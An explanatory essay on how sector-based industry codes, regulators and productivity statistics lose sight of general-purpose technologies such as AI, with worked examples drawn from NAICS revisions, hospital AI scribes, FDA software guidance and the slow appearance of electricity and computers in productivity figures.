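# How sector-based regulation and statistics can lose sight of a general-purpose technology such as AI

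## General-purpose technologies and government by sector

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. Governments measure and regulate much of the economy by sector, a sector being a group of activities, such as health care or finance, that statisticians or the law treat as one unit. Statistical offices sort workplaces into industries, and separate regulators oversee medicines and banks. Because a general-purpose technology does not belong to any one sector, it is unclear how much of its use, and of the risks that come with it, these officials will miss.

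### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in a 1995 paper, and most later definitions descend from theirs. They gave such technologies three features: wide use, continued improvement, and complementary invention by users. (Economists shorten the name to GPT, which is now also the name of OpenAI's family of AI models, so it is safer to spell it out.)

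Wide use is the easiest to see. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts electricity's share of the power in American factories at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Computers began as specialists' machines. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey judge that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify as a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. AI is partway to wide use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 20 per cent of American businesses were using it in early May 2026, including close to 40 per cent in the information sector (publishing, software, telecommunications), 34 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail.

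As a general-purpose technology improves, its cost falls. Electricity became cheaper as utilities built large central power stations and joined them into wider networks. For computing, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) compare two graphics processors in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. A $349 processor in 2007 delivered 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 one in 2024 delivered 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by 24 per cent a year for 17 years. AI runs on these processors, and better methods have reduced its cost further. The cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months up to 2024.

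Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that each advance in the core technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it, which encourages complementary invention. Electric motors saved factories some energy, but the larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead drive shafts, buildings could have a single storey, and managers could place machines in the order of the work. Makers of electronic goods likewise added their own advances to each new generation of microchips. Baily and colleagues list complementary inventions for AI, including programming assistants, toolkits that connect models to robots, and software agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims.

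Of the three features, complementary invention causes the most difficulty for officials who work by sector. Users adapt the technology to their own needs, so the AI in a bank differs from the AI in a hospital, and an official familiar with only one of them knows only part of the technology. Yet both may rely on the same model, which neither the bank nor the hospital built.

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology was an open question until recently. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) preferred to treat it as a large technical system, closer to a power grid than to a single invention. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, thought AI still needed new innovations before it could serve many commercial sectors. More recently, the OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* finds that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code,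 appears to have all three features. Baily and colleagues reach the same view, based on evidence they call suggestive.

Defenders of the category of general-purpose technologies acknowledge that its boundaries are blurred. Bekar and colleagues use six characteristics to identify these technologies. Each must have a wide array of uses, start out crude and evolve over a long time, and have no close substitutes. It must also complement three kinds of technology: those that support it, those it makes possible, and those that change economic, social or political life. Bekar and colleagues still describe the difference between general-purpose technologies and others as "a matter of degree".

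The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the label "general-purpose technology" was useful. He argued that the cotton gin had large effects though it did only one job, while the felt-tipped pen is extremely general-purpose and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails their test because it has plenty of close substitutes, and that nothing in the theory stops a single-purpose invention from being important. Field's harder objection was that steam, electricity and computing may have histories too different for anyone to learn much about one from another. Bekar and colleagues answer by analogy that economists find it useful to sort firms into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive industries, though no sharp line divides them.

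That is a fair defence of having a category, but it does not show that lessons carry over from electricity to AI, and the record gives reason for caution. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared the spread of electric power through manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It found no general productivity bonus, and gains that varied widely. David and Wright, who like the concept, worried that the growing list of supposed examples "may be getting out of hand".

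Little of this matters for the question of sectors, because the strain on a sector-based view is also a matter of degree. It grows with the number of sectors that use a technology and with how far each one adapts it. Not every clear example of a general-purpose technology causes trouble. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as general-purpose, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all depend on them, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without upheaval. American law also accommodated them through a 1968 radiation statute, under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a health agency, sets safety standards for lasers in both supermarket scanners and operating theatres.

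### Why governments work by sector

One good reason for organizing government by sector is expertise. Judging a drug trial takes different training from judging a bank's capital, even when the drug company and the bank use the same AI model. A wrong answer in a prescription also does a different kind of damage from one in a loan application, and detecting it takes different evidence.

Sector boundaries also reflect legal history. Legislatures tend to act after a particular disaster and to write the law around it. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed around a hundred Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which, much amended, now determines which hospital software the FDA may regulate. The boundaries between agencies accumulated through laws like this one, and few legislators ever tried to divide the whole economy among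 agencies.

Statisticians have their own reason for using sectors. Measuring whether manufacturing has grown since 1990, or whether Canada's has grown faster than Mexico's, requires consistent categories. Such data can even reveal the effects of a general-purpose technology. David and Wright could show that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of American manufacturing industries in the 1920s only because earlier economists had compiled figures for each group. Because the increase was so widespread, they suspected causes common to all of manufacturing, chiefly electrification.

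Finally, organizing government by sector makes accountability clearer. If something goes wrong in a hospital, patients and legislators know which minister or agency head to question. An office responsible for a technology in every sector would have to answer for hospitals, banks and railways at once, and could shift the blame to any of them.

Governments do most of this sector-by-sector work through three instruments. Industrial classifications are official lists of industry codes, such as the North American system shared by the United States, Canada and Mexico. Statisticians assign a code to each establishment, meaning a single workplace or producing unit. Sector regulators are public bodies whose legal powers cover one sector. Foresight is organised work by governments or experts to anticipate future technologies and risks. Governments often divide this work by sector too, among bodies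 such as the health and transport ministries.

### Three ways to lose sight of a technology

People who complain that government "cannot see" AI may mean that nobody records it, that several bodies record parts of it but nobody combines them, or that somebody sees it but has no power to act. It helps to distinguish these problems because they have different remedies, and a single case can involve all three.

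A hospital might subscribe to an AI assistant that listens to consultations, drafts the notes and suggests treatments to the doctor. A software firm sells the assistant and runs it on a general-purpose model that it rents from an AI laboratory. The laboratory is the model's developer. The software firm and the hospital are both deployers, since each uses the model in its own product or service.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly to draft notes from consultations. Of these hospitals, 85 per cent had models from third-party developers. Use has grown quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a figure of 31.5 per cent for 2024, but this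 covers only AI built into the hospital's patient-record system. The matching figure for 2025 is 61 per cent rather than 77.

A hospital has a hospital's industry code and a software firm has a software publisher's, and neither code records the AI model that connects them. Surveys record more. Hospitals told the American Hospital Association, whose data Richwine and colleagues analysed, whether their AI came from the vendor of their record system, a third party or their own staff. But any of these could be supplying the same laboratory's model. About half of the hospitals with AI described some of it as self-developed, which Richwine and colleagues think most likely means a commercial model that the hospital has modified. Three hospitals could therefore give three different answers and still depend on one supplier. If that supplier's model failed, the AI at all three hospitals would fail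 together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the survey answers would not have shown the risk.

Now suppose that the laboratory updates the model and the assistant occasionally starts leaving a patient's allergy out of the notes. Omissions are the most common error in such tools, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group. The hospital finds a few faulty notes. The software firm collects complaints from a few dozen hospitals. The laboratory hears from firms in law and insurance whose products have also started dropping details. Each has only part of the evidence, and no one is responsible for combining it. A health ministry's foresight team would have the same problem, since it would be studying hospitals while its counterparts studied courts and insurers.

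Pooling the reports afterwards may not give a reliable picture. *From model failure to system harm*, a proposal for tracing AI failures in health care, notes that counts of adverse events lack a reliable denominator (how often staff used the tool) and often cannot isolate the AI's part in what went wrong. Hospitals' own checks are also uneven. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals about predictive AI, such as tools that forecast which patients will deteriorate. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 47 per cent monitored most or all of their models after installation and tested them for accuracy and bias, though on their own patients. A third did none of these things for most of their models.

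The remaining possibility is that somebody sees the problem but cannot act on it. Doctors in the medical group reviewed the drafts and caught errors, but the group found it difficult to check safety independently because the underlying models are proprietary, and it could judge only their output. A regulator can be in a similar position. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, software that supports doctors' decisions falls outside the FDA's powers over medical devices if it meets four criteria. One is that it must not analyse medical images. If the hospital's assistant meets all four, the FDA may know a great deal about it and still have no authority over it as a device.

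Regulators sometimes have a power and choose not to use it. In January 2026 the FDA eased its enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The agency's commissioner presented the change as a help to innovation in AI, although *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither of the two documents issued that day specifically mentions AI. People may disagree with the decision, but the agency made it as a matter of policy rather than because it overlooked the technology, and better statistics or broader legal powers would not by themselves reverse it.

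### Telling a systematic loss from an occasional one

Officials often miss things, so even a long list of the times they missed electricity, computers or AI would not show that working by sector was the cause. The claim that the loss is systematic means that people who apply the sector-based rules correctly will still miss the technology, and will miss more of it as it spreads.

If dividing government by sector causes it to lose sight of general-purpose technologies, the same loss should recur with different technologies and in different countries, for the same reason each time. The errors should lean towards undercounting, since a mixture of overcounts and undercounts would look more like noise. The same statisticians and regulators should also do better with narrow technologies of similar importance, such as a new class of drugs, because these fall within one sector. This last comparison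 is the one people most often skip. Electricity, computing and AI come to mind as examples partly because they turned out to matter and somebody went back to study the delay, while lasers rarely come up.

The claim that sector-based regulation and statistics can lose sight of general-purpose technologies would be doubtful if sector bodies noticed these technologies about as soon as they noticed narrow ones. It would also be weaker if they missed general-purpose technologies because of small budgets or deliberate choices, or if routine updates within each sector were enough to fix the problem.

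The Census Bureau asked a sample of businesses about their use of AI and calculated a rate for each sector, so sector statistics can show the use of AI. But those rates came from the added questions, not from the industry codes. The introduction to Orrell's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), by Rinehart, Orrell, Lane and Brynjolfsson, describes AI as "neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry", so somebody had to think of the technology first and then decide to ask about it. If that is the usual pattern, sector statistics systematically miss such technologies until someone asks about them, the problem is fairly easy to correct, and the best measure of it in each case is the number of years that passed before anyone asked.

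## How industrial classifications assign a technology to industries

An industry code records what a workplace mainly produces, not which technologies it uses. The United States, Canada and Mexico share one list of codes, the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Many other countries use the United Nations' list, ISIC, or an adaptation of it, such as the European Union's NACE. All three systems follow similar rules, under which a general-purpose technology has no industry of its own.

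### From a workplace to a code

Statisticians assign industry codes to establishments rather than companies, so a company with many sites can have several codes. This works better for a restaurant chain than for a technology company that designs chips, runs data centres and sells advertising. Statistics Canada warns in *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) that putting such a company in one sector misrepresents the range of its activities.

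Each establishment gets a single code, for its primary activity. Ideally this is the activity with the largest share of production costs and capital investment, but statisticians often lack those figures and use revenue, shipments or employment instead. The Census Bureau (2024) gives the example of a hotel with a restaurant. If the hotel earns more from rooms than from meals, the whole establishment gets a hotel code, and its cooks and waiters count as hotel workers. If a separate business runs the restaurant, that business gets a restaurant code, even if the kitchen is identical.

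The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) groups establishments into industries by how they produce goods and services. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates federal statistics, calls this the system's single principle of grouping in *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024), the notice that began the latest US revision. A doctor's office, a hospital and a walk-in clinic can all give the same flu shot, but they belong to three industries because they work differently.

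The categories must also cover the whole economy without overlapping, so that the industry figures add up to the national total. This rules out an industry made up of AI users. Hospitals, banks and shops that use AI would either have to leave their present industries, which would make the figures for health care, finance and retail incomplete, or be counted twice.

The three countries revise the list every five years. They negotiate changes to the first five digits of a code, and each country may change the sixth digit on its own.

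ISIC and NACE also give each unit one code for its main activity, though ISIC's compilers consider the nature and use of products as well as how firms make them. Under NACE, coders usually measure activities by value added, choose the largest broad category, and then narrow down within it. Suppose a firm creates 40 per cent of its value added in one kind of manufacturing and 20 per cent in each of three computing services. Coders classify it as a computing firm because the services together make up 60 per cent, and its manufacturing, the largest single activity, does not appear in the figures.

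### One AI system under five codes

The AI assistant that drafts a hospital's consultation notes depends on workplaces in at least five industries. Under the 2022 edition of NAICS, their codes would probably be these:

| Workplace | Code | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that makes the chips | 334413 | Semiconductor and related device manufacturing |
| Data centre that runs the model | 518210 | Computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting |
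| Laboratory that develops and licenses the model | 513210 | Software publishers |
| Consultant who connects the assistant to patient records | 541512 | Computer systems design services |
| Hospital that uses the assistant | 622110 | General medical and surgical hospitals |

None of these five industries covers only AI. Factories under 334413 also make chips for cars, and data centres under 518210 also host shops' websites, so adding up the five would not give a figure for AI. The classification also leaves out some of the supply chain, because most of the advanced chips used for AI are made in Taiwan and appear in American statistics as imports.

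A hospital that subscribes to an AI assistant for writing notes keeps its industry code, 622110, even if the software writes every note. If the hospital builds a model with its own staff, those engineers count as hospital workers, just as a hotel's cooks count as hotel workers. If it stops using an outside transcription firm, the figures might show transcription shrinking and software publishing growing, but neither change would be linked to AI.

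NAICS groups workplaces by production process, and AI changes production processes, so hospitals that use it heavily could in time become a separate industry. But OMB requires anyone proposing a new industry to show that its processes are unique and clearly separable from those of other industries. That would be hard to show for hospitals that use AI, because they have wards, nurses and operating theatres like other hospitals.

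NAICS once distinguished some industries by their use of the internet. For about twenty years it had separate codes for activities such as online shopping and internet publishing. *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (Dorsett, 2022), a presentation by the co-chair of the American committee that maintains the codes, lists the removal of this distinction. OMB reasoned in *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Updates for 2022* (2021) that the internet had become generic. An online clothes shop now has the same code as a clothes shop in a mall.

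The committee followed its own principles, and the codes still recorded less about the internet once nearly everyone was using it, which is good evidence that the loss of information is systematic. The decision was also sensible, since a shop that sells both online and over the counter fits neither category. The Census Bureau still reports online sales, but it has to ask businesses for the figures.

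### The 2027 revision

In spring 2026, Statistics Canada announced changes to its industrial classification, for release in January 2027. New industries include electric vehicle battery manufacturing, power storage systems and short-term rentals, while asbestos mining and one-hour photofinishing lose their separate codes. In the information and cultural industries sector, which includes data centres and software publishers, the agency counted 29 proposed wording changes and no structural changes.

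Someone raised the need to review subsector 518, computing infrastructure, because of data centres' growing role in AI and cloud computing. Statistics Canada deferred the review to the next revision, due in 2032, because Canada, the United States and Mexico had not discussed the subject in their meetings, Canadian research on it was only beginning, and little time remained. Statistics Canada can revise the classification between editions in exceptional circumstances (Statistics Canada, 2023), and it updated the 2017 edition twice, but changing a whole subsector would need the other two countries' agreement.

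Batteries, a narrow technology, got a code within one revision cycle, while AI did not. However, a data centre is also a distinct kind of workplace, and it already has a code. The delay there came from the revision schedule, and Statistics Canada could correct it in 2032 without changing any principle of classification.

An industry qualifies for a code only if statisticians can collect and publish data on it, which depends partly on whether a sample survey would find enough of its members. Statistics Canada sets no minimum size, because an industry concentrated in one sector or region may pass this test while a larger one "spread throughout the economy" may fail. The criterion applies to proposed industries, and AI use is not one, but it shows how being spread out can count against an activity whatever its size.

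The American proposal, open for comment until 12 August 2026, would merge 46 industry codes into broader ones and split two, according to *Take Action*, a campaign page from the U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce. The codes for data centres, software publishers and chip factories are not among them. The three codes for making computers, storage devices, and terminals and other peripherals would all be merged, so AI servers may end up in the same category as printers and keyboards.

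One of the two codes to be split covers streaming services and social networks. The other covers the rental of miscellaneous consumer goods and includes party-rental centres. The American Rental Association (2025) had asked for an event-rental industry. The revision may therefore give event-rental companies a more exact code, but it leaves the classification of data centres unchanged.

On 24 July, Targeted News Service reported, the Center for Business and Public Policy asked the government to separate large-scale computing infrastructure from the rest of its industry and to clarify where AI model development belongs. The proposal presumably did not already make these changes.

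Most merging of industries in NAICS has a practical motive. The Census Bureau (2024) notes that it must sometimes withhold figures for an industry because the data are poor or would reveal confidential information. Combining industries may allow it to publish more.

### Whether AI should have its own code

OMB's principles provide some support for an AI code. Under them, OMB is to give special attention to emerging industries and to producers of advanced technology, and it accepts that missing an important development in a classification has drawbacks. AI laboratories and the data centres built for them are workplaces with recognisable staff and equipment. With a code, officials could track their employment, wages and output, and compare them across the three countries.

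The small number of leading laboratories is one practical difficulty in creating a separate AI industry. An industry needs enough establishments for agencies to publish data without revealing figures for individual firms. OMB says this is rarely a major concern nationally, but many programmes publish figures by state, city or county, and in most places an AI industry would have one or two companies or none.

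The more serious objection is that an AI code would count only suppliers. A hospital that uses AI would remain under 622110, and readers might mistake the new industry's output for the size of AI in the economy. Similarly, electric utilities have long had industry codes, but those codes don't record how many factories replaced their drive shafts with electric motors.

OMB often responds to demands for cross-industry data by pointing to a second list, the North American Product Classification System, begun in 1999. It classifies what establishments sell, so statisticians can use it to add up flu shots from doctors, hospitals and clinics. In principle, they could use the same method to add up sales of AI software by publishers, consultants and chip companies. A hospital's own use of AI would still not show up, because the hospital sells treatment.

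Industrial classifications have the same trouble with other fields. USDA's *Measuring the Bioeconomy* (2024), which nine federal bodies worked on, recommended changing both the industry and product lists to capture activities that use biological resources. OMB replied that some proposals in this area may fit better in product data. Dorsett's research agenda for 2027 also included robots.

The case for leaving the codes alone is stronger than someone who wants to see AI in the statistics may expect, because each revision breaks some series of figures. The 2022 edition created 111 new industries out of 156 old ones, according to *Small Business Size Standards* (2022), a rule proposed by the Small Business Administration, and anyone comparing figures across the change has to convert one set into the other. Information, the sector with most of the software industry, has been revised significantly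 in every edition. It is already hard to tell how that sector has grown since 1997, which a researcher studying AI would want to know.

Revisions to the codes also take years to appear in published statistics. The Census Bureau plans to move most of its economic surveys from the 2017 codes to the 2022 codes by the end of 2027, when the 2027 codes will already be out. At that pace, a code adopted in 2032 might not appear in most surveys until about 2037.

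A separate code for large-scale computing infrastructure seems worth the disruption it would cause, because those workplaces are distinct and increasingly numerous. The case for a code for AI developers is less clear. A code for AI users would not work, because they are not an industry under any reading of the rules.

### Grouping firms by their words or their people

Alex Bishop, Juan Mateos-Garcia and George Richardson proposed that British statistics group companies by the language they use to describe themselves on their websites, rather than by the official list of industries. New groups can then emerge as soon as firms start using new words, without a committee's approval, and a firm can be close to two groups at once.

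Grouping firms by how they describe themselves is unreliable because firms choose their words for their own reasons. A start-up looking for investors has an incentive to call itself an AI company, while a hospital's website describes its maternity ward and not its note-taking software. There is also no official correct grouping to check the results against. In Orrell's volume, the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith calls the results of sorting AI documents by topic largely arbitrary.

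The Census Bureau's use of text to classify businesses gives some idea of the error to expect. Its machine-learning tool, BEACON, suggests existing NAICS codes to businesses that describe their work in their own words. In a pilot, the bureau checked about 7,000 responses from businesses whose correct code it already knew. BEACON included the right code among its suggestions 90.1 per cent of the time, and respondents then picked it 83.7 per cent of the time, so about a quarter of the answers were wrong even though the categories were fixed. The tool still saved a great deal of work by reducing the number of written descriptions that needed manual coding from 500,000 in the 2017 economic census to 166,000 in 2022.

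The economist Julia Lane's "industries of ideas" method uses employment records to find where experts in a technology work, then groups their employers into an industry, whatever their official codes. Owen-Smith suggests that American states could do this with administrative data they already hold. Lane criticises using new PhD graduates to measure investment in AI, because it is uncertain how much they contribute to the field's progress, and suggests tracking experts who attend AI conferences.

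Tracking where AI experts work could find an AI team inside a bank or a carmaker, which no industry code would reveal. Critics mostly doubt that this can be done widely and quickly enough. The economist Diane Coyle points out that such methods take a lot of resources, and that timely figures are often more useful than precise ones that come months later. Prasanna Tambe, who studies how firms use AI, says there is no reliable, current data on AI professionals. Even with better data, the method would show only where people build and adapt AI, so it could miss a hospital that rents its AI assistant and employs no AI experts.

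Lane and her co-authors want these new classifications to both inform and draw on the federal statistical system, which seems the right aim. Methods based on text or people work well for finding suppliers and specialist users. To find ordinary users, statisticians still have to ask businesses whether they use the technology.

### When two agencies code the same workplace

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) both use NAICS, but they often assign different codes to the same establishment because the Census Bureau looks mainly at what it sells and BLS looks mainly at what its employees do. If most of an online retailer's employees pack boxes in a large warehouse, the Census Bureau may classify it as a retailer and BLS as a warehouse.

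The Census Bureau can link about 5.1 million single-location businesses to a record at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It took the industry codes for 48 per cent of them from BLS, so agreement on those businesses does not show that the agencies classify alike. The two agencies' codes match for another 31 per cent and differ for about a fifth, or roughly 1.1 million businesses. Excluding the copied codes, the agencies agree on only about 60 per cent of businesses.

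Chips complicate the measurement of AI because the measured size of the American semiconductor industry depends on which agency's figures one uses. The Census Bureau reserves code 334413 for firms that physically make semiconductors and own the materials. BLS also includes firms that own only the designs and pay others to manufacture the chips, as many of the best-known AI chip companies do. The Census Bureau tried to identify such firms with extra questions in several economic censuses, but respondents misunderstood the questions, and the bureau dropped them in 2022.

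The two agencies' counts of ordinary hospitals, department stores and oil refineries also differ widely, so new technology does not explain all of the disagreement. The Census Bureau is still studying why these counts differ, but the difficult cases it lists include industries undergoing rapid technical change and digital activities that cross industry lines. No body is responsible for settling such differences. The committee that maintains NAICS may discuss them but cannot rule on them, and the Census Bureau has suggested that OMB lead a working group that could settle them.

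### Codes that decide contracts

Statisticians say they design the codes only for statistics. OMB says the needs of agencies that use the codes for other purposes "play no role in its development or revision". Statistics Canada rejected a proposal to rearrange transport industries around policy reporting requirements. It also does not base its decisions on an industry's perceived importance, so a government's wish to regulate AI would not be a reason to create an AI code.

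Other agencies use the codes anyway. *Prevailing Rate Systems* (2023), a proposal from the federal personnel office (OPM), concerns the NAICS codes used in the surveys that help set pay for the government's manual workers. This use of the codes outside statistics probably affects small businesses most. The official who issues a federal contract assigns it a NAICS code, and that code's size limit determines which bidders count as small and can therefore compete for contracts reserved for small firms.

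A change made for statistical convenience can therefore alter which firms compete. USWCC explains that merged industries take the highest size limit in the group. Custom millwork shops, whose limit is now 500 employees, would join office furniture makers, whose limit is 1,100. Agencies may reserve contracts for women-owned firms in a list of industries. The two codes due to be split are on that list, but their replacements are not. The merged industries would also stop producing separate data, which the government uses to decide which industries belong on the list. USWCC is campaigning against the changes and chooses its examples accordingly, but the rules work the same way whatever its position.

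In August 2026 the SBA, which sets the size limits, proposed replacing its nearly 1,000 size categories with 338 broader ones, based on the first four digits of the industry codes. SBA (2026) estimates that the change would make over 110,000 more employers count as small businesses. SmallGovCon reported that the agency later extended the comment period to 20 November 2026.

NAICS was never meant to define markets, although SBA describes it in the proposed rule as a way "to group similar firms into markets". Doctors, hospitals and clinics compete to give flu shots but belong to three separate industries, and firms with similar production processes may have no customers in common.

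AI services worsen the mismatch between technologies and industry codes. A public hospital buying an AI note-taking assistant could reasonably classify it as software, data processing or systems design. If a federal agency bought the same product, the code it chose could determine which companies were small enough to bid.

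## Why electricity and computers were slow to appear in productivity statistics

Economists calculate productivity, the amount produced from given inputs, for the industries defined by official classifications. Electricity and computers both spread through those industries for years before productivity growth picked up. Either the gains had not yet arrived or statisticians could not measure them. This is easier to judge for electricity, because census officials recorded how much of it factories used.

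### Electric motors in American factories

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers replaced these engines with electric motors, which they probably first used in 1883. Motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 25 per cent in 1909, and took about another decade to pass half. The economic historian Paul David suggested in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos, or electric generators, "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

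Many early electric motors replaced a factory's steam engine and drove the same shafts and belts. A single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Group drive came next, with a motor and a short shaft for each group of machines, and it typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product. Cutting that fuel by a quarter lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent, so even perfect statistics would have shown almost no gain.

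The larger gains came from separate motors and new floor layouts. At a meeting in 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These accounts come from people who were keen on electricity, so they probably describe the better cases, but in all of them fuel savings were not the main benefit.

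Manufacturers had sensible reasons to wait. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to older plants that still worked well enough to make replacement unprofitable. Giving each machine its own motor also required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as sharing one, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and many small firms could not buy electricity until utilities expanded. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

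The rebuilding had a large effect on productivity when it came. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of capital and labour had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. David and Wright calculate that it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by half in the next ten years. Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour well. Still, output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most.

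Part of the delay arises because a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread to more than half of production, as David (2000) points out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 20 per cent and takes 20 years to spread from 5 to 50 per cent of production, along an S-shaped curve. At the start, few producers switch each year, and the method adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth. When it reaches 50 per cent of production, it adds about 0.8 points because many more producers switch each year, although each gains the same as before.

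Historians can trace the spread of electric power because the manufacturing census asked factories in every industry about the horsepower of their engines and motors. In 1889, for example, printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all motor capacity in manufacturing, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). Officials kept the usual industry categories and added a question about use, as the Census Bureau now does with AI.

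Horsepower, however, does not distinguish a motor that turns an old shaft from one built into a lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed power internally, so Devine had to date the shift from one to the other using engineers' debates, textbooks and machine tool designs. Census officials could therefore tell which industries had motors but not which factories had reorganised around them, and most of the gain came from reorganising.

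### How economists calculate productivity growth

In July 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark gave a name to the productivity paradox, in which businesses invest heavily in a new technology and the statistics show little gain. Solow had himself helped to establish the method behind many of those statistics, growth accounting, in the 1950s. It divides the growth of output into three parts:

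growth of output = (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

Suppose labour earns 70 per cent of national income and capital 30 per cent. In one year labour grows by 1 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and output by 3 per cent. Labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth in output and capital for 1.2. The remaining 1.1 points are the growth of total factor productivity, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called "a measure of our ignorance". Nobody observes it directly, and it includes any errors in the other figures as well as any real improvement in methods.

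Computers can affect productivity statistics in several places. If a computer maker learns to build better machines with the same staff and equipment, total factor productivity rises in computer manufacturing. If a bank buys the machines, its capital grows, and its output per worker may rise even if its total factor productivity does not. The bank's total factor productivity rises only if its output grows by more than the extra capital explains, for instance because it finds a better way to process loans.

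Calculating productivity requires quantities, but for most products statisticians have only sales in dollars. They convert sales into quantities by dividing by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured productivity. Suppose a computer maker has sales of $10 million in each of two years, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 15 per cent. Its real output has risen by nearly 18 per cent, but its recorded output stays the same if the price index shows no change.

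### Sectors whose output is hard to measure

The Harvard economist Zvi Griliches argued that most computers had gone to sectors where statisticians could not measure the results. In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (1998), a reprint of his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association, he imagined a scale of measurability from wheat to lawyers' services. As a rough division, he counted agriculture, mining, manufacturing, and transport and utilities (including communications) as reasonably measurable, but not construction, trade, finance, other services or government.

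The measurable sectors produced 48.7 per cent of American output in 1947 and 30.9 per cent in 1990. In 1992 the unmeasurable sectors received 72 per cent of private investment in computers. Finance, insurance and real estate alone accounted for 37.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for manufacturing. Griliches's better-known figure of over three-quarters also counts purchases by consumers and government.

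Suppose computers raise productivity by one percentage point a year in every sector, but statisticians record the gain only in the measurable sectors. The recorded gain for the whole economy would be about 0.49 points a year with those sectors' 1947 share of the economy, and about 0.3 points with their 1990 share. Recorded productivity growth would therefore have slowed by almost 0.2 points a year, even though the actual gain had not changed.

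This example exaggerates the loss, since statisticians do record some gains in services. Some of the output they miss is also counted elsewhere. If nobody records the extra work a law firm does for a carmaker, national output is still correct as long as statisticians count the cars properly. To allow for this, Griliches looked at consumer spending instead and estimated that about 47 per cent of it went on things that were hard to measure. On that basis, the one-point gain would show up as roughly half a point.

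Productivity statistics missed some of the benefits of computers. Cash machines saved bank customers time, but customers' time is not counted in a bank's output. David also gives the example of airline reservation desks that answer the telephone 24 hours a day. Griliches was more doubtful about the benefits of other uses of computers. The securities industry had expanded greatly, and he thought cheap computing might mainly have made it easier for traders to compete for the same profits.

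### Computer prices and the return to research

Until 1986 the American national accounts treated computer prices as unchanged, although a committee had recommended better treatment of quality improvements 25 years earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, then introduced an index that estimated a computer's price from characteristics such as speed and memory. The new index fell by about 15 per cent a year or more, and the bureau revised its figures back to 1972. About a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s came from this correction.

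The bureau, however, had corrected prices for only one industry. It had not corrected the prices of the semiconductors that computer makers bought, so the statistics showed computer makers' output growing very fast and their inputs growing much too slowly. This exaggerated productivity growth in computer manufacturing. The bureau also made no correction for makers of instruments and communications equipment, who used much of the same technology.

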